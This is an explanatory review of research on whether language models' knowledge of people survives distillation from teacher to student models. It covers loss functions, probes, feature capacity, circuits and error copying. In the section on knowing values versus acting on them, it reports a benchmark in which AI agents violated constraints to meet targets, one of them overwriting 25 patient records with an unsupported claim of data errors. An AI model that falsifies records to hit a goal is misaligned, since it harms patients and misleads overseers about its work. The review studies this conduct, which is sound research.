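# Does a language model's picture of people survive when later models are trained on its outputs?

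## What a model's picture of people is, and how it could pass to another model

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. People wrote most of that text, so a model that predicts it well also learns a great deal about people: what different groups believe, how they live, what they find hard and what they care about. This knowledge is the model's picture of people. Developers now often train a new model (the student) partly on the outputs of an older one (the teacher), so the student learns about people partly from those outputs. Developers call this training distillation when the student is supposed to copy the teacher's behaviour.

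In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used text written by R1, its large model that reasons at length before it answers, to train several smaller models. One of them was built on Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba. Most of the text consisted of worked problems in fields such as mathematics and code, and DeepSeek judged the smaller models mainly by their scores on such problems. A school might use the Qwen-based model to draft exam questions, or a polling firm might use it to pilot a questionnaire. A high score in mathematics doesn't show whether the model can still tell which questions weak pupils will get wrong, or whether it has a fair idea of what a small religious minority thinks about schooling or what worried parents care about most.

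### The parts of the picture

Surveys can directly check one part of the picture, the model's expectations about people and groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated respondents with real ones on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real people, but appear to explain 60–69% among simulated people. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% for real people and up to about 67% for simulated ones.

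Other researchers report that models make members of a group too alike. *Population Fidelity* (2026) summarises work in which models came close to a population's average answer but missed much of the range of positions within it. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) cites evidence that a model prompted with a demographic identity reduces that group to a stereotype. This fault sounds like the opposite of the previous one, but the two are consistent, because if simulated members of a group all answer nearly alike, the group label accounts for most of the variation that remains.

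A second part of the picture is a model of what a particular person thinks, feels or knows. Psychologists test for this in children with the false-belief task, in which the child watches a character put an object in one place, sees the object moved while the character is away, and has to say where the character will look for it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review attempts to give such tasks to language models. In one, an assistant wrote forty new stories so that the model could not have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. In another, the psychologist Tomer Ullman took a story about a mislabelled bag of popcorn and made the bag transparent, so that the character could see what was inside. GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the character held a false belief. Later work removed many of these errors by spelling out what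 a transparent bag lets a person see, which suggests that the model's difficulty was only partly with reasoning about beliefs and partly with working out what the character could see. These models are old, and their scores are a poor guide to current systems. Their sensitivity to wording still matters when comparing a student model with its teacher on a handful of stories.

In practice the mind that matters most is usually the user's. A tutor, for example, has to judge what a learner will find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to estimate the difficulty of exam questions that already had difficulty ratings from real test-takers (over 300 medical students per question for the United States medical licensing exam). The rank correlation between estimated and actual difficulty, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for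 unrelated ones, averaged 0.28 across models and exams. GPT-4.1 reached 0.44, while GPT-5, which is better at solving problems, reached only 0.34, so being able to solve a problem evidently does not make a model good at judging who will struggle with it.

The remaining part of a model's picture of people is knowledge of what they value. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote possible responses to each, with each response expressing one of the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, such as security or benevolence. When they named a value and asked four models to pick the matching response out of four, the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. When they let ten models choose freely, the models' value profiles were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Correlations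 between pairs of human participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of that spread must be noise, since each person answered little more than a hundred scenarios and each model answered thousands. But the average human profile had a correlation of 0.99 with the average model profile, so here too the models reproduce the human average but not the variation among people.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

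A model that can identify the considerate option may still not take it. Huang and colleagues also gave their models a standard values questionnaire and compared the answers with the choices in the scenarios. The correlation was only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for people, so people's choices don't closely match their stated values either. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found a persistent mismatch between the values that models state and the dialogue they then write, even when they reason explicitly in between.

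The gap is starker when a model acts as an agent with a target to meet. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests this in 40 scenarios. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial needs 50 eligible people a day, but the database contains 30. One model, Minimax-M2.7, claimed without evidence that the other patients' laboratory values were data-entry errors, and overwrote 25 records so that the patients would qualify. Across 12 models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.8% (Grok 4.20). When the 11 offending models were later asked to judge their own runs, they marked between 61% and 96% of the violations as unethical, depending on the model. The scenarios are artificial, and language models did the scoring without human verification, so these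 rates should not be expected in real use. The results still show that ignorance of the rule cannot explain most of the violations.

In distillation, a student model could inherit both its teacher's knowledge of what people value and its teacher's disposition, meaning how it tends to weigh considerations such as avoiding harm to patients against meeting a quota. A student could answer every question about patients' interests as its teacher does and still falsify records more often than the teacher.

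### How the picture could pass from teacher to student

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Write *q(v)* for the teacher's probability of token *v* and *p(v)* for the student's. The most direct form of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, usually by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

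$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{v} q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The teacher's probability weights each term, so the penalty is large where the teacher gives a token substantial probability and the student gives it almost none. The sum is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a prompt asks whether a member of some group supports a policy, and the teacher gives 90% to "yes" and 10% to "no". A student that gives them 99% and 1% has a penalty of 0.14 (in natural-log units). If the student gives "no" zero probability, the penalty is infinite. This version of KL therefore helps preserve minority answers, provided the teacher gives them some probability.

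Often a developer has only the teacher's text, for example because the teacher's owner sells answers but keeps the probabilities private. The student then learns to imitate that text, token by token. With unlimited text, imitation would have the same optimum as matching probabilities, but a finite sample may leave out rare answers, and the student cannot learn those from the text. For example, an answer that the teacher gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from a hundred samples.

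On-policy distillation reverses the roles: the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. According to Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use it in the later stages of training. For a prompt *x* and a response *ŷ* that the student has written, the standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;\hat y\sim p}\Big[\sum_{t} D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\Big]$$

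where *p<sub>t</sub>* and *q<sub>t</sub>* are the student's and the teacher's probabilities at step *t* of that response. The order inside the KL has changed, hence the name reverse KL, and now the student's own probabilities do the weighting. The loss punishes a student for saying what the teacher would not say and is lenient about what the student leaves out. In the example above, the student with 99% and 1% pays 0.07 instead of 0.14, and the student that drops "no" completely pays only 0.11. A perfect match is still the best possible result under either version. The difference matters when a student is too small to match the teacher everywhere, or when training stops early.

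Implementations also differ in how much of the teacher's distribution they use. The full-vocabulary variant compares every token. A top-*k* variant compares only the *k* tokens that the student considers most likely and discards the rest, which may include tokens that express an unusual opinion. The most common variant, which also takes the least compute, looks only at the token the student wrote and uses the difference between the student's and teacher's log-probabilities for it, which equals the reverse KL on average. In the successful runs that Li, Zuo and colleagues studied, the top tokens that student and teacher shared held 97–99% of the probability, and training on those tokens alone worked as well as training on the whole top-*k* set. Their tests were competition mathematics, where the remaining few per cent hardly matter, but they might matter for the views of a small group.

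The loosest route is synthetic data, which is model-written text that a developer mixes into a larger training set. Like imitation, it transmits only samples, and these may come from several teachers. The human text in the training set can supply some of what the samples lack. If each model writes the data for the next and little human text is added, losses can build up into what researchers call model collapse.

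The student's starting point matters whatever the route. A student that starts from the teacher's own base model (the model as it was before the training step in question) already has most of the same picture, so agreement after training may show only that the training did no damage. A student built on another developer's base, like DeepSeek's Qwen-based one, already has its own picture, which the new training may overwrite or leave unchanged. A shared base also seems to matter when a trait passes from teacher to student through data unrelated to that trait.

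An experiment by Li, Zuo and colleagues shows that distillation can overwrite nearly all of a student's earlier gains. They took a small model that reinforcement learning had made better at mathematics and distilled it on-policy from its earlier version. The student fell back almost exactly to its old level. They then repeated the distillation with a larger teacher from the same family. This teacher scored slightly higher than the student, but the student fell back just as far, so the teacher's score did not predict what the student would learn. The experiment did not test the models' pictures of people, but it gives some reason to doubt that a good teacher can only add to a student's picture.

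### Four ways to check what survived

The obvious way to check whether a teacher model's picture of people has passed to a student is to ask both models the same questions and compare their answers. An experimenter can ask a model to state how a group's opinions divide, or read the probabilities it assigns to each answer option. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures how often these two methods disagree on the most likely answer for the same group and question. A comparison of teacher and student has to use the same method for both, or a difference between methods will look like a change in the picture.

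A second check is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some concept from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Keller and Eisenmann describe one that told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy from a single layer of Llama-3-8B. But high accuracy can be misleading. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with accuracies of 0.94–0.98. A classifier that saw only the wording of the conversations reached 0.92–0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether the model represents its users at all. Similarly, a probe that works equally well on a student and its teacher might be picking up the wording of the prompt in both cases.

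Steering tests whether a concept affects a model's output by adding a direction for that concept to the activations. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), adding a direction for expertise raised the reading level of the models' answers, and subtracting it lowered the level. Steering and probing are not interchangeable. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in each of three models. In 59 of 60 cases, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best changed behaviour. So a probe might still detect a concept in a student model whose answers depend on it less than the teacher's did.

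The last check compares the model with data from people, such as surveys, exam results and recorded choices. Only this check can show whether the picture is true. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) shows why examining the model's internals cannot replace it. Using Pew Research Center opinion surveys, it tests separately whether a demographic identity is readable in a model, whether what the model encodes is faithful to the survey, and whether the model uses it when answering. It finds that these three properties do not always occur together. Replacing the whole identity in an ordinary prompt moved the answers by less than 2% of their error. Steering naively through the identity sometimes pushed predictions further from the survey.

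### Fidelity to the teacher, fidelity to humans

A student model can score well when compared with its teacher but badly when compared with people, or the reverse. For example, if political views explain 65% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles in the teacher's picture of people, against 10% among real Americans, a student that reproduces the 65% exactly matches the teacher perfectly but represents people poorly. If the student's figure drifts down to 40%, it copies the teacher less faithfully but represents people more accurately. This could happen in practice because models tend to share their errors. Li, Chen and colleagues found that the models' difficulty estimates agreed more with one another than with the experience of real test-takers.

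Their results include the DeepSeek student, whose difficulty estimates correlated with human difficulty at 0.27, compared with 0.40 for R1 and 0.35 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B. On the medical questions the student's correlation was −0.01. These results are weak evidence that training on R1's text made the Qwen model somewhat worse at judging what people find difficult. The R1 in the comparison was the May 2025 revision, which came out after the student and so cannot have taught it. The correlations also measure only how well each model's estimates match human difficulty, not how closely the student's estimates follow its teacher's.

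Evaluations of distilled models seldom report either kind of fidelity for anything to do with people. They report a headline score. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, a position paper, argues that this practice rests on a "retention assumption". If *m* is the headline metric, *T* the teacher, *S* the student and *c* some other capability that matters in use, the assumption is

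$$m(S)\approx m(T)\;\Rightarrow\; c(S)\approx c(T)$$

The inference is invalid, and Wang explains why by treating distillation as a "lossy projection". A teacher's behaviour has many dimensions, but training and testing cover only a few of them, and nothing constrains the rest. Wang lists rare modes, minority classes and human heterogeneity among the capabilities a student may lose unnoticed. In one supporting case, tests of distilled code models altered programs without changing what they do, and found discrepancies in behaviour of up to 62% that accuracy scores had not revealed.

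The argument's logic is hard to dispute, but it establishes only that unnoticed loss is possible. The evidence that it happens comes from scattered earlier studies, and Wang says the checklist of 50 papers is not a systematic review. Wang also grants that distillation is meant to discard something, that a narrow, low-risk tool may need little more than a good headline score, and that some divergence from a teacher is an improvement. None of these objections defeats Wang's modest proposal that developers publish a short statement of which capabilities matter for the intended use, which of them they measured, and which losses they accept.

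Wang defines the loss for a capability as the average discrepancy between teacher and student on inputs where that capability matters. For the picture of people, the inputs could be survey questions about small groups, and the discrepancy could be the KL divergence between the two models' answers. This loss would detect a student whose answers no longer reflected what a minority thinks, but not one that had copied its teacher's stereotype exactly, because the loss would then be zero.

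## Whether a teacher's internal concepts reappear in the student

A student that gives the same answers as its teacher to familiar questions may still compute them differently. Suppose the teacher infers whether a user is a beginner and adjusts its explanation to suit, while the student has only learned that certain opening phrases go with simple explanations. The two will agree on most ordinary requests but disagree when an expert opens with one of those phrases. Few test sets contain enough unusual cases to expose the difference, so some researchers look inside both models for the same concepts. They count as a concept anything that a linear probe can read from a weighted sum of a model's activations.

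### Close answers, different concepts

The last step of a language model is simple enough for exact mathematics. The model turns a text *x* into a vector *f(x)* of *m* numbers, and it has a fixed vector *g(v)* of the same length for each token *v* in its vocabulary. The inner product of the two vectors is the token's logit, *u<sub>v</sub>(x)*, and the logits determine the probabilities:

$$q(v\mid x)=\frac{\exp(u_v(x))}{\sum_w \exp(u_w(x))},\qquad u_v(x)=f(x)\cdot g(v)$$

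If two models assign the same probability to every token after every text, and their vectors *f(x)* span all *m* dimensions, then those vectors can differ only by an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. A linear probe can then read the same concepts from both models. Real students, however, never match their teachers exactly. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that what close probabilities imply about the vectors depends on how one measures closeness.

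They compare two distances. One, *d<sub>KL</sub>*, is the teacher-weighted KL defined earlier, averaged over texts. The other is the logit distance, where *u* and *u′* are the logits of teacher and student:

$$d_{logit}^2=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_v\big(u_v(x)-u'_v(x)\big)^2$$

Adding a constant to all of a model's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, so the logit distance is computed after shifting each set of logits to average zero. A token's shifted logit is its log-probability minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary. The logit distance weights all tokens equally, whereas the KL divergence weights each token by the teacher's probability.

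Suppose the teacher gives some token a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup>, the student gives it 10<sup>−12</sup>, and the two agree on everything else. This token adds 10<sup>−6</sup> × ln(10<sup>6</sup>), or about 0.000014, to the KL divergence, and even a thousand such tokens would add only 0.014. But the two log-probabilities for this one token differ by 13.8, so the squared logit distance is about 190.

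These tokens matter even though neither model will ever write most of them, because each logit is a measurement of *f(x)* and nearly all of the measurements come from tokens that are very unlikely in the context. A teacher's guess that the user is a teenager, for example, might slightly shift the probabilities of thousands of words it is not about to use. Training on the KL does almost nothing to make the student reproduce those shifts.

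The theorem for concepts is easiest to see through its proof idea. Suppose a linear probe can read a concept from the teacher's final vector. One can then rewrite that probe as a weighted sum of the teacher's logits, with weights that form a matrix *A*. Apply the same weights to the student's logits. If the student's logits are close to the teacher's, the result must be close too, and the student's logits are themselves linear in its own final vector, so this is a linear probe on the student. Nielsen and colleagues' bound is

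$$\min_{\text{probes}} D_{KL}(\text{concept}\,\|\,\text{student's probe})\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\|A\|^2\,d_{logit}^2$$

where ‖*A*‖ measures how far the weights can magnify a difference. The bound is tight when the concept has a clear effect on the logits, and weak when it barely affects any of them.

No comparable guarantee follows from a small KL. A small logit distance always implies a small KL, but the reverse holds only if both models give every token at least some minimum probability *τ*:

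$$d_{logit}^2\;\le\;\frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{KL}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, *τ* cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL is at least 23 million. Even an excellent KL of 0.01 then guarantees only that the squared logit distance is below about 234,000, which is too loose a bound to be useful in practice.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of birds. They trained a teacher to sort the pictures into 33 classes, and also trained it so that a linear probe could read another attribute, such as crest colour, from its final vector. They then distilled students from the teacher's output distribution, using either KL divergence or one of two versions of the logit distance. All the students classified birds about as well as the teacher, with 92–93% accuracy against its 91%. A probe for the other attribute was right 92% of the time on the teacher, 75% and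 72% on the two kinds of logit student, and 6% on the KL student, where guessing would give 3%.

The failure is dramatic, but the blind spot in the KL probably doesn't explain all of it. The students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL than the students trained on the KL itself. So the KL students had not minimised the KL as far as possible, and part of the failure may be because the KL was hard to optimise. The experiments also included no language models, and the models they did use were tiny by comparison (the final vector had ten numbers). Nielsen and colleagues point out that other researchers do find linearly similar representations in models trained with cross-entropy, a loss closely related to the KL. This is compatible with their theorem, which shows only that a small KL does not guarantee similarity. They also warn that a teacher's ranking of implausible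 tokens may be mostly noise, in which case training a student to match every logit would waste effort on copying that noise.

For language models, the result is a reason to doubt that a low distillation loss means the student has learned the teacher's concepts. There is more reason for doubt with top-*k* methods, and more still when the student is trained on text alone.

### Knowledge that the teacher does not show

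In the bird experiment, crest colour could be read from the teacher's internals but was not one of the classes the teacher reported. Students trained on logits still learned most of it, while students trained on the KL learned almost none. So a student can learn a concept from a teacher's logits even when the concept is absent from the teacher's answers.

This matters when a developer has trained a teacher not to use something, for example not to infer a user's religion from the way they write. Such training, often called unlearning when it aims to remove the knowledge completely, can change what a model writes while leaving the knowledge in its activations. By the reasoning above, a student trained from scratch on the teacher's text, or on its most likely tokens, should mostly fail to acquire what the teacher no longer shows. A student that matches every logit has a better chance of acquiring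 it, if the inference still affects the final vector. If the inference stays in the middle layers and doesn't affect any token, no method that uses only outputs can transmit it. All this assumes that the student doesn't already have the knowledge, as it might if it were built on the teacher's own base model.

### What a narrow student has to drop

A student that is too small will lose some of the teacher's concepts whatever the training objective. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) try to calculate how much a student must lose. They start from superposition, the idea that a network represents many more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes little confusion as long as few features are active at once. For instance, a feature for legal Latin and a feature for toddlers' speech could overlap safely because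 hardly any text activates both.

Let *α* be the sparsity of the features, so that each one is active in a fraction 1 − *α* of cases. Sarkar and Deka take from the theory of compressed sensing, which deals with recovering sparse signals from few measurements, a formula for the number of features that each dimension can support. A student of width *d<sub>S</sub>* can then hold

$$F_S=d_S\,g(\alpha),\qquad g(\alpha)=\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

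features. If the teacher has *F* features, ranked by importance, the student keeps the top *F<sub>S</sub>* and drops the rest. The loss can't fall below the total contribution of the dropped features:

$$L^*(d_S)=\sum_{i=F_S+1}^{F} I_i\,\mathbb{E}[x_i^2]$$

where *I<sub>i</sub>* is a feature's importance and *x<sub>i</sub>* its activation. In their measurements on a real model, importance is simply the average squared activation. A feature that is seldom active therefore ranks low, however much it matters to the people it concerns. If a teacher had a feature for the customs of a small religious community, it would be among the first to go.

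The theorem assumes that the features are sparse, that the student allocates its capacity in the best possible order, and that the width of its hidden layer is the main bottleneck. The capacity formula also cannot be right in general. Capacity should be one feature per dimension when features are always active, as Sarkar and Deka state, but their formula goes to infinity in that case. The formula gives sensible values at the high sparsities in their experiments. In their tests on 48 configurations of a toy network, predicted and actual floors had a correlation of 0.93. It is unclear how close the predictions were in absolute terms, because Sarkar and Deka report a mean absolute percentage error of 93.9% and treat it as if it were an accuracy.

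For the test on a language model, Sarkar and Deka used Pythia-410M, an open model with a width of 1,024. They trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split activations into individual features, and counted about 28,700 features in a middle layer, each active less than 1% of the time. At that sparsity a dimension supports about 27 features, so holding them all would take a width of 1,065, slightly more than the teacher's. They then distilled the model into students of five widths. The narrowest, with a width of 128, has room for 3,446 features and must drop the other 25,219, or 88%. Its loss levelled off at 1.32 nats per token (a nat is the natural-log unit of the KL). Each wider student had a lower loss, down to 0.59 for the one as wide as the teacher.

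According to the theory, a full-width student should have lost almost nothing, so nearly all of the 0.59 must have some other source. Sarkar and Deka treat the 0.59 as a fixed baseline and fit a scale factor for the rest. The resulting curve matches the five losses very well (R² = 0.993), but five points are not many. The narrow students also had far fewer parameters (18 million at width 128, against 405 million at full width), so the experiment can't separate the effect of width from that of parameter count. It is plausible that small students lose the features that are least active, but these results are modest evidence for the exact formula.

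### Why six concepts survived

If the narrowest student has lost 88% of the teacher's features, one might expect probes to fail on it. Sarkar and Deka tried six concepts. For each they took 2,000 texts with the property and 2,000 without it, averaged the activations of a middle layer over each text, and trained a probe on 80% of the texts. The accuracies on the remaining texts, in per cent, were:

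| Concept | Teacher | Student, width 1,024 | Student, width 768 | Student, width 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a question? | 74.0 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 75.0 |
| Is it French? | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| Does it contain code? | 84.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 | 86.9 |
| Is it about sports? | 96.5 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 94.1 |
| Is it a legal text? | 97.8 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 97.4 |
| Is it a medical text? | 97.6 | 97.4 | 97.5 | 97.1 |

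At width 128, the average absolute change in accuracy was 1.27 points, and accuracy rose for two of the six concepts. With 800 test texts per concept, most of these changes are no larger than expected by chance.

Sarkar and Deka's explanation for the puzzle is that a broad category such as French text draws on hundreds of features, so a student that drops most of them still keeps enough to recognise the category. The loss comes from thousands of fine features that each contribute almost nothing. For example, a student could lose the features that distinguish one French dialect from another, and a probe for French would not detect the loss.

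This explanation makes sense, but the probes were too easy to test it properly. A program that counted words could probably spot French, sports and medical texts quite well, so the probes would succeed on almost any model that keeps track of vocabulary. A better test would probe for fine distinctions and check whether they disappear in the order the theorem predicts. Sarkar and Deka name this as the next step.

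None of the six concepts is about people. A model's picture of people includes some broad categories, such as whether a text is about children, that would probably survive as French does. It also includes many fine distinctions, such as between a user who is confused and one who is just impatient, or between the views of two branches of the same church. These seem more like the features in the tail, though nobody can be sure without measuring how active they are.

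### How distillation rearranges the teacher's mechanisms

A probe tests whether information is present in a model. To learn how the model uses it, researchers trace circuits, which are small sets of components that do a particular job. The components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process it at each position. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2, a 12-layer model, with DistilGPT2, a distilled version with six layers. They gave both models number sequences hidden among other words ("Van done in 1. Hat done in 2 ...") and asked for the next number. To measure how much a component matters, they replaced its activations with averages from scrambled examples and recorded how far the model's preference for the right answer fell.

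The student kept the outline of the teacher's method. Both models have one head that detects the numbers, one that moves them to the end of the text, and one that attends to the last number to find its successor. But the student depends on each head much more. Disabling the detecting head reduces the preference for the right answer by 33% in the teacher and 88% in the student. The reductions are 42% and 73% for the moving head, and 35% and 78% for the successor head. The teacher evidently has other components that can partly replace a disabled head, and the student has few.

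Other parts of the teacher had merged or vanished. One MLP in the student resembles two in the teacher and seems to perform the functions of both in computing the next number. The student has no counterpart to a teacher head that attends to repeated items, or to a teacher MLP that wrongly pushed the answer towards repeating the last number. Losing that MLP was an improvement. Haskins and Adams found broadly similar changes on a task about people's names, where the model must complete a sentence in which John gives a bottle of milk to Mary. They also found them in two other teacher-student pairs. In one of those pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 4-billion-parameter student, the gap in robustness was much smaller.

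They also propose a score for how similar two models are internally. It matches each teacher component with the most similar student component, then checks whether the two matter equally to the task. On the number task, GPT-2 and its student scored 0.95. BERT and its student, which read text in both directions, scored 0.89, even though they were closer in performance than the GPT-2 pair. This contrast is less striking because BERT was weak at the task and its student slightly preferred the wrong answer. Still, like the bird experiment, it suggests that similar performance is a poor guide to similar internals.

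Distillation may not be responsible for all of this. A model with six layers has fewer components than a model with twelve, so each would have to do more even if the smaller model had never had a teacher. To separate the two causes, we need a control of the same size trained without a teacher. Kang and Kim (2026) include such a control in *What Do Students Learn?*, though only for image classifiers. They trained 20 teachers, 20 students and 20 otherwise identical models without a teacher, then sorted the features of all 60 into common clusters. The students shared 170 clusters with the teachers, while the models without a teacher shared 96. So the teachers' outputs, and not only the students' size, shaped what the students represented.

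The direction of the change matters for rare groups. Kang and Kim found that the models trained without a teacher had many features that were active for only a few images, whereas the teachers and students had far fewer. They consider this an improvement, since such features probably reflect quirks of those images. That may be right for a benchmark of a hundred common objects, but in a model's picture of people, a feature's rarity alone doesn't show whether it reflects a quirk of a few texts or represents a community about which people have written little.

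### Which combinations of words a student keeps

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, look at combinations of words instead of internal components. Their example is the phrase "green hand", a beginner, whose meaning does not follow from "green" and "hand" separately. They define the interaction between words by hiding them in turn. Write *v* for the model's score for the correct answer when only the listed words are visible. For two words the interaction is then

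$$I=v(\text{green, hand})-v(\text{green})-v(\text{hand})+v(\text{neither})$$

and a similar sum works for any number of words. The interactions add up exactly to the model's score, so they are a complete account of how the visible words contribute to it, although they say nothing about which components do the work.

The researchers applied this to six distillation methods in three model families. After distillation, students relied on a smaller number of strong interactions, and most of the others had shrunk almost to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning on human-written answers did not do this to the same degree. The researchers conclude that distillation keeps the teacher's most important interactions and discards the rest.

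The overlap figures are less impressive than that summary suggests. If the strongest tenth of the teacher's interactions is compared with the strongest tenth of the student's, a tenth of them would coincide by chance. For the students listed in the paper's main comparison, the overlap was already 20–22% before distillation and was 21–32% afterwards, depending on the method and the model. In one case it fell slightly. Even after the most successful distillation, more than two-thirds of the teacher's strongest interactions were not among the student's strongest.

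The interactions that vanish most are complex ones, which involve at least a third of the words in the instruction. Wang and colleagues follow earlier work in regarding most of these as noise, and they found that a training penalty on them improved the students' scores in most tests. But some complex interactions are useful, since students that shared more of them with the teacher also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.81), and making the penalty too strong reduced both the overlap and the scores.

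People often convey their feelings through such combinations. Whether "that's great, thanks" expresses gratitude or anger may depend on a complaint several sentences earlier, and whether a question shows confusion may depend on what the writer has already got right. A student that loses complex interactions could be worse at reading such messages and still do well on instruction-following tests, which mostly reward overlap with a reference answer. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but their method would suit it well, since one could compute the interactions on messages whose emotional meaning depends on context.

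### Students learn the teacher's mistakes most readily

The evidence so far suggests that a student copies its teacher only in part. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) compared models' outputs, not their internals, but used unusually careful controls. They trained more than 4,000 models on images, sounds and text. These included ordinary students and two kinds of control: models that started from the same weights but learned without a teacher, and models whose "teacher" gave every answer the same probability and so provided no information. A student's agreement with its teacher is evidence of transfer only if it exceeds the agreement of both controls.

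In many of the experiments on image models, little transferred from teacher to student. The uninformative teacher often produced the most accurate students, so a student's accuracy doesn't prove transfer. Transfer was clearer in Nano-GPT, a very small language model that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. Distillation raised the student's agreement with the teacher by up to 10% over the better control when the teacher's predictions were wrong, and by just above 2% when they were right. In a separate experiment, students copied a particular error that had been planted in their teacher.

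Part of this difference is almost inevitable. Models trained on the same text tend to get the same things right, so the controls already agree with the teacher on most of its correct predictions, and the student has little room to agree more. Models trained separately often make different mistakes, because there are many ways to be wrong. The difference is therefore weak evidence that distillation favours errors as such. A "wrong" character in the Shakespeare text may also be a good alternative that the author happened not to choose.

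The finding is still important for a picture of people. A student could also learn from human text much of what its teacher gets right about people, but it can learn the teacher's peculiarities, including its misjudgements, only from the teacher. If a teacher greatly exaggerates how far politics determines people's attitudes to gender roles, for example, distillation is likely to bring the student's picture closer to that exaggeration than human text would have.

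A larger student does not solve the problem, because it also reproduces more of the teacher's errors. Mason-Williams and colleagues varied the student's width from 10% to 100% of the teacher's. As the width increased, the extra agreement on correct predictions rose about 2.4 times, and the extra agreement on errors rose more than five times. Wider students reproduce more of the teacher, as Sarkar and Deka's theory would suggest.

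### Copying a mechanism for false beliefs

Ordinary distillation may leave the student to find its own method, but a developer could instead train it to use the teacher's. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) tests this on false-belief stories, which require tracking what a person believes. In one example, Tom moves Sarah's book from a drawer to a shelf while she is away.

The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that the researchers had trained to follow instructions, and the students had 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. The method has three steps:

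1. Find the attention heads in each model that matter most for the task, by disabling heads and measuring the fall in accuracy.
2. Pair each student head with the teacher head whose removal has the most similar effect.
3. Train the student to give the teacher's answers and, at the same time, to make each head's activations resemble those of its partner.

For the third step they need a measure of resemblance that works for models of different sizes. They use centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It takes a batch of stories and calculates, separately for each model, how similar every two stories are in a head's activations. It then compares the two sets of similarities. A CKA of 1 means that the patterns are the same and 0 means that they are unrelated. The full loss is

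$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{task}+\lambda\sum_{c}\big(1-\mathrm{CKA}_c\big)$$

where the sum runs over the pairs of heads and *λ* sets how much resemblance counts. The accuracies for the 3-billion-parameter student were as follows. In the last column the researchers had disabled every head outside the circuit.

| Model | Whole model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Student before training | 0.58 | 0.56 |
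| Student after standard distillation | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Student with heads paired at random | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Student with heads paired by effect | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The improvement over standard distillation is statistically significant on 1,000 test items, but it is only two points, and most of the gap to the teacher remains. A score of 0.65 is also not strong if the drawer and the shelf are the only plausible answers, since guessing between them would score 0.5.

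In the right-hand column, standard distillation raised the whole student's accuracy by five points, but the circuit by itself was no better than before. The student evidently improved by changing something outside the circuit. It may have learned a sound method there, or a shortcut that works for these stories. A transparent bag easily misled earlier models, so a developer would want to test both students on altered stories before trusting either.

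Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether the student had acquired the teacher's mechanism, but only with the smallest student and on a different task, identifying which object is in which box. The CKA similarity between paired heads was 0.37 before training, 0.41 after training on the teacher's answers and 0.71 with the new method. When they ranked each model's heads by causal effect on the answer, the correlation between the student's and teacher's rankings was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on answers and 0.55 with the new method. Most of the increase in similarity therefore came from the explicit matching, and little came from learning the answers.

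The method has narrow uses because it requires access to the teacher's activations, a known circuit for the skill and a student that already has a weak form of the skill. Researchers have traced circuits for tracking simple false beliefs. A developer would first have to find the circuits for broader skills, such as judging what a pupil will find hard or what a grieving user needs, and these skills may not have compact circuits.

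### What a probe can establish

None of these studies trained a probe for a user's age, a character's emotion or a speaker's belief on both a teacher and its student. The experiment would not be expensive, but how to interpret its result would depend on several design choices.

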